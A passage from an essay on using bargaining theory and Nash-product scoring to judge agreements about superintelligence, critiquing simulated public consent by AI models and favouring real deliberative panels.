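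To choose between methods, they weigh the resources each method uses against the quality of the agreement it is likely to produce. They measure quality by multiplying together how much each person gains compared with having no agreement, as in the Nash bargaining solution. An agreement in which two people gain 4 each scores 16. It beats one in which they gain 1 and 9, which scores 9 despite having the larger total.

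Multiplying gains protects people who would get very little, but it differs from Scanlon's test because its result can depend on how many people are on each side. Levine and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume the aim is mutual benefit, and they mention principles that no one could reasonably reject as a different possible aim. Suppose everyone gains 1 under one arrangement, while under another one woman gains only 0.01 and everyone else gains 1.5. The woman has the strongest complaint, since she loses 0.99 under the second arrangement and each of the others would lose only 0.5 under the first. With 11 other people, the product favours the first arrangement. With 12, it favours the second (1.5¹² × 0.01 is about 1.3), even though her complaint is the same.

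A simulation also needs a model of each kind of person. If the model comes mostly from what people write online, it will probably be worst at representing those who write least, such as young children and the very poor. And if a developer uses its own system to simulate the public's agreement to its next system, the approval is in effect the developer's own.

The theory doesn't recommend simulation for a decision this large anyway. Levine and colleagues regard actual bargaining as particularly important for new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement, and superintelligence fits that description well. By their formula, a method that takes more resources is worth using if the expected improvement in the result outweighs them, and the resources needed for even a thousand panels would be very small compared with the harm from a mistake about extinction. Simulated people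 could still be useful earlier, by suggesting objections that a real panel might miss. The panel could then check those objections with real people in the position being simulated.
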